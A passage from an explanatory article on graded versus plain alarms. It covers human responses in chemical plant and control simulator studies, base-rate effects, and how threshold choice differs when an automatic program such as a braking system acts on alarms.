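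In the follow-up, many of the 14 people whose signal had four levels in effect treated it as having two. Ten ignored almost all of the weakest warnings, and half responded to at least 90% of the next level up, much as they did to full alarms. This simplification may be why a plain alarm with a strict threshold worked so well.

Few tests have been done in other settings. *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) compared two-state and three-state alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues count it among the studies that together suggest graded alarms help people respond to more true alerts and fewer false ones. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found no benefit from a third level in alerts about conflicts between aircraft. But those alerts indicated how close the aircraft were,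 so they may not be a fair test of alarms that indicate probability.

All the chemical plant experiments also used a fault rate of 30%, because rarer faults would have made the sessions too long. An accuracy of 88% led people to act on nearly every strong alarm, but with one hazard in 10,000 situations, even the strong alarm in the example above was right only 41% of the time.

### When a program receives the signal

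The findings on trust and attention are about how people respond to monitors and their false alarms, so they don't apply to a fallback that starts automatically, such as a braking program.

The better threshold can depend on whether a person or a program responds to the alarms. In the chemical plant, people missed fewer faulty containers with the strict plain alarm than with the sensitive one, because they ignored fewer of its alarms. A program that acted on every alarm would do better with the sensitive threshold, missing one faulty container instead of seven.

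| Threshold | Missed by a program | Needless repairs | Cost if errors are equally bad | Cost if a miss is 999 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 | 39 | 40 | 1,038 |
| Strict | 7 | 10 | 17 | 7,003 |

The strict threshold is better for the program too if a miss and a needless repair are equally bad. If a miss is far worse, the sensitive threshold is better, even though it would be the wrong choice for people who stop responding.

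The base-rate problem still applies. If one situation in 10,000 were hazardous, a car that braked at every alarm would stop needlessly about 100 times for every hazard it detected, and those stops would harm passengers and following drivers.

Graded signals can reduce that harm. In the example with two thresholds, the car could brake for the 170 strong alarms and only ease off the throttle for the 9,928 weak warnings. It would then brake needlessly 100 times in a million situations instead of 9,999 times. But it would also respond less strongly to 29 real hazards, so developers would have to test how many of those it could still avoid after slowing down.
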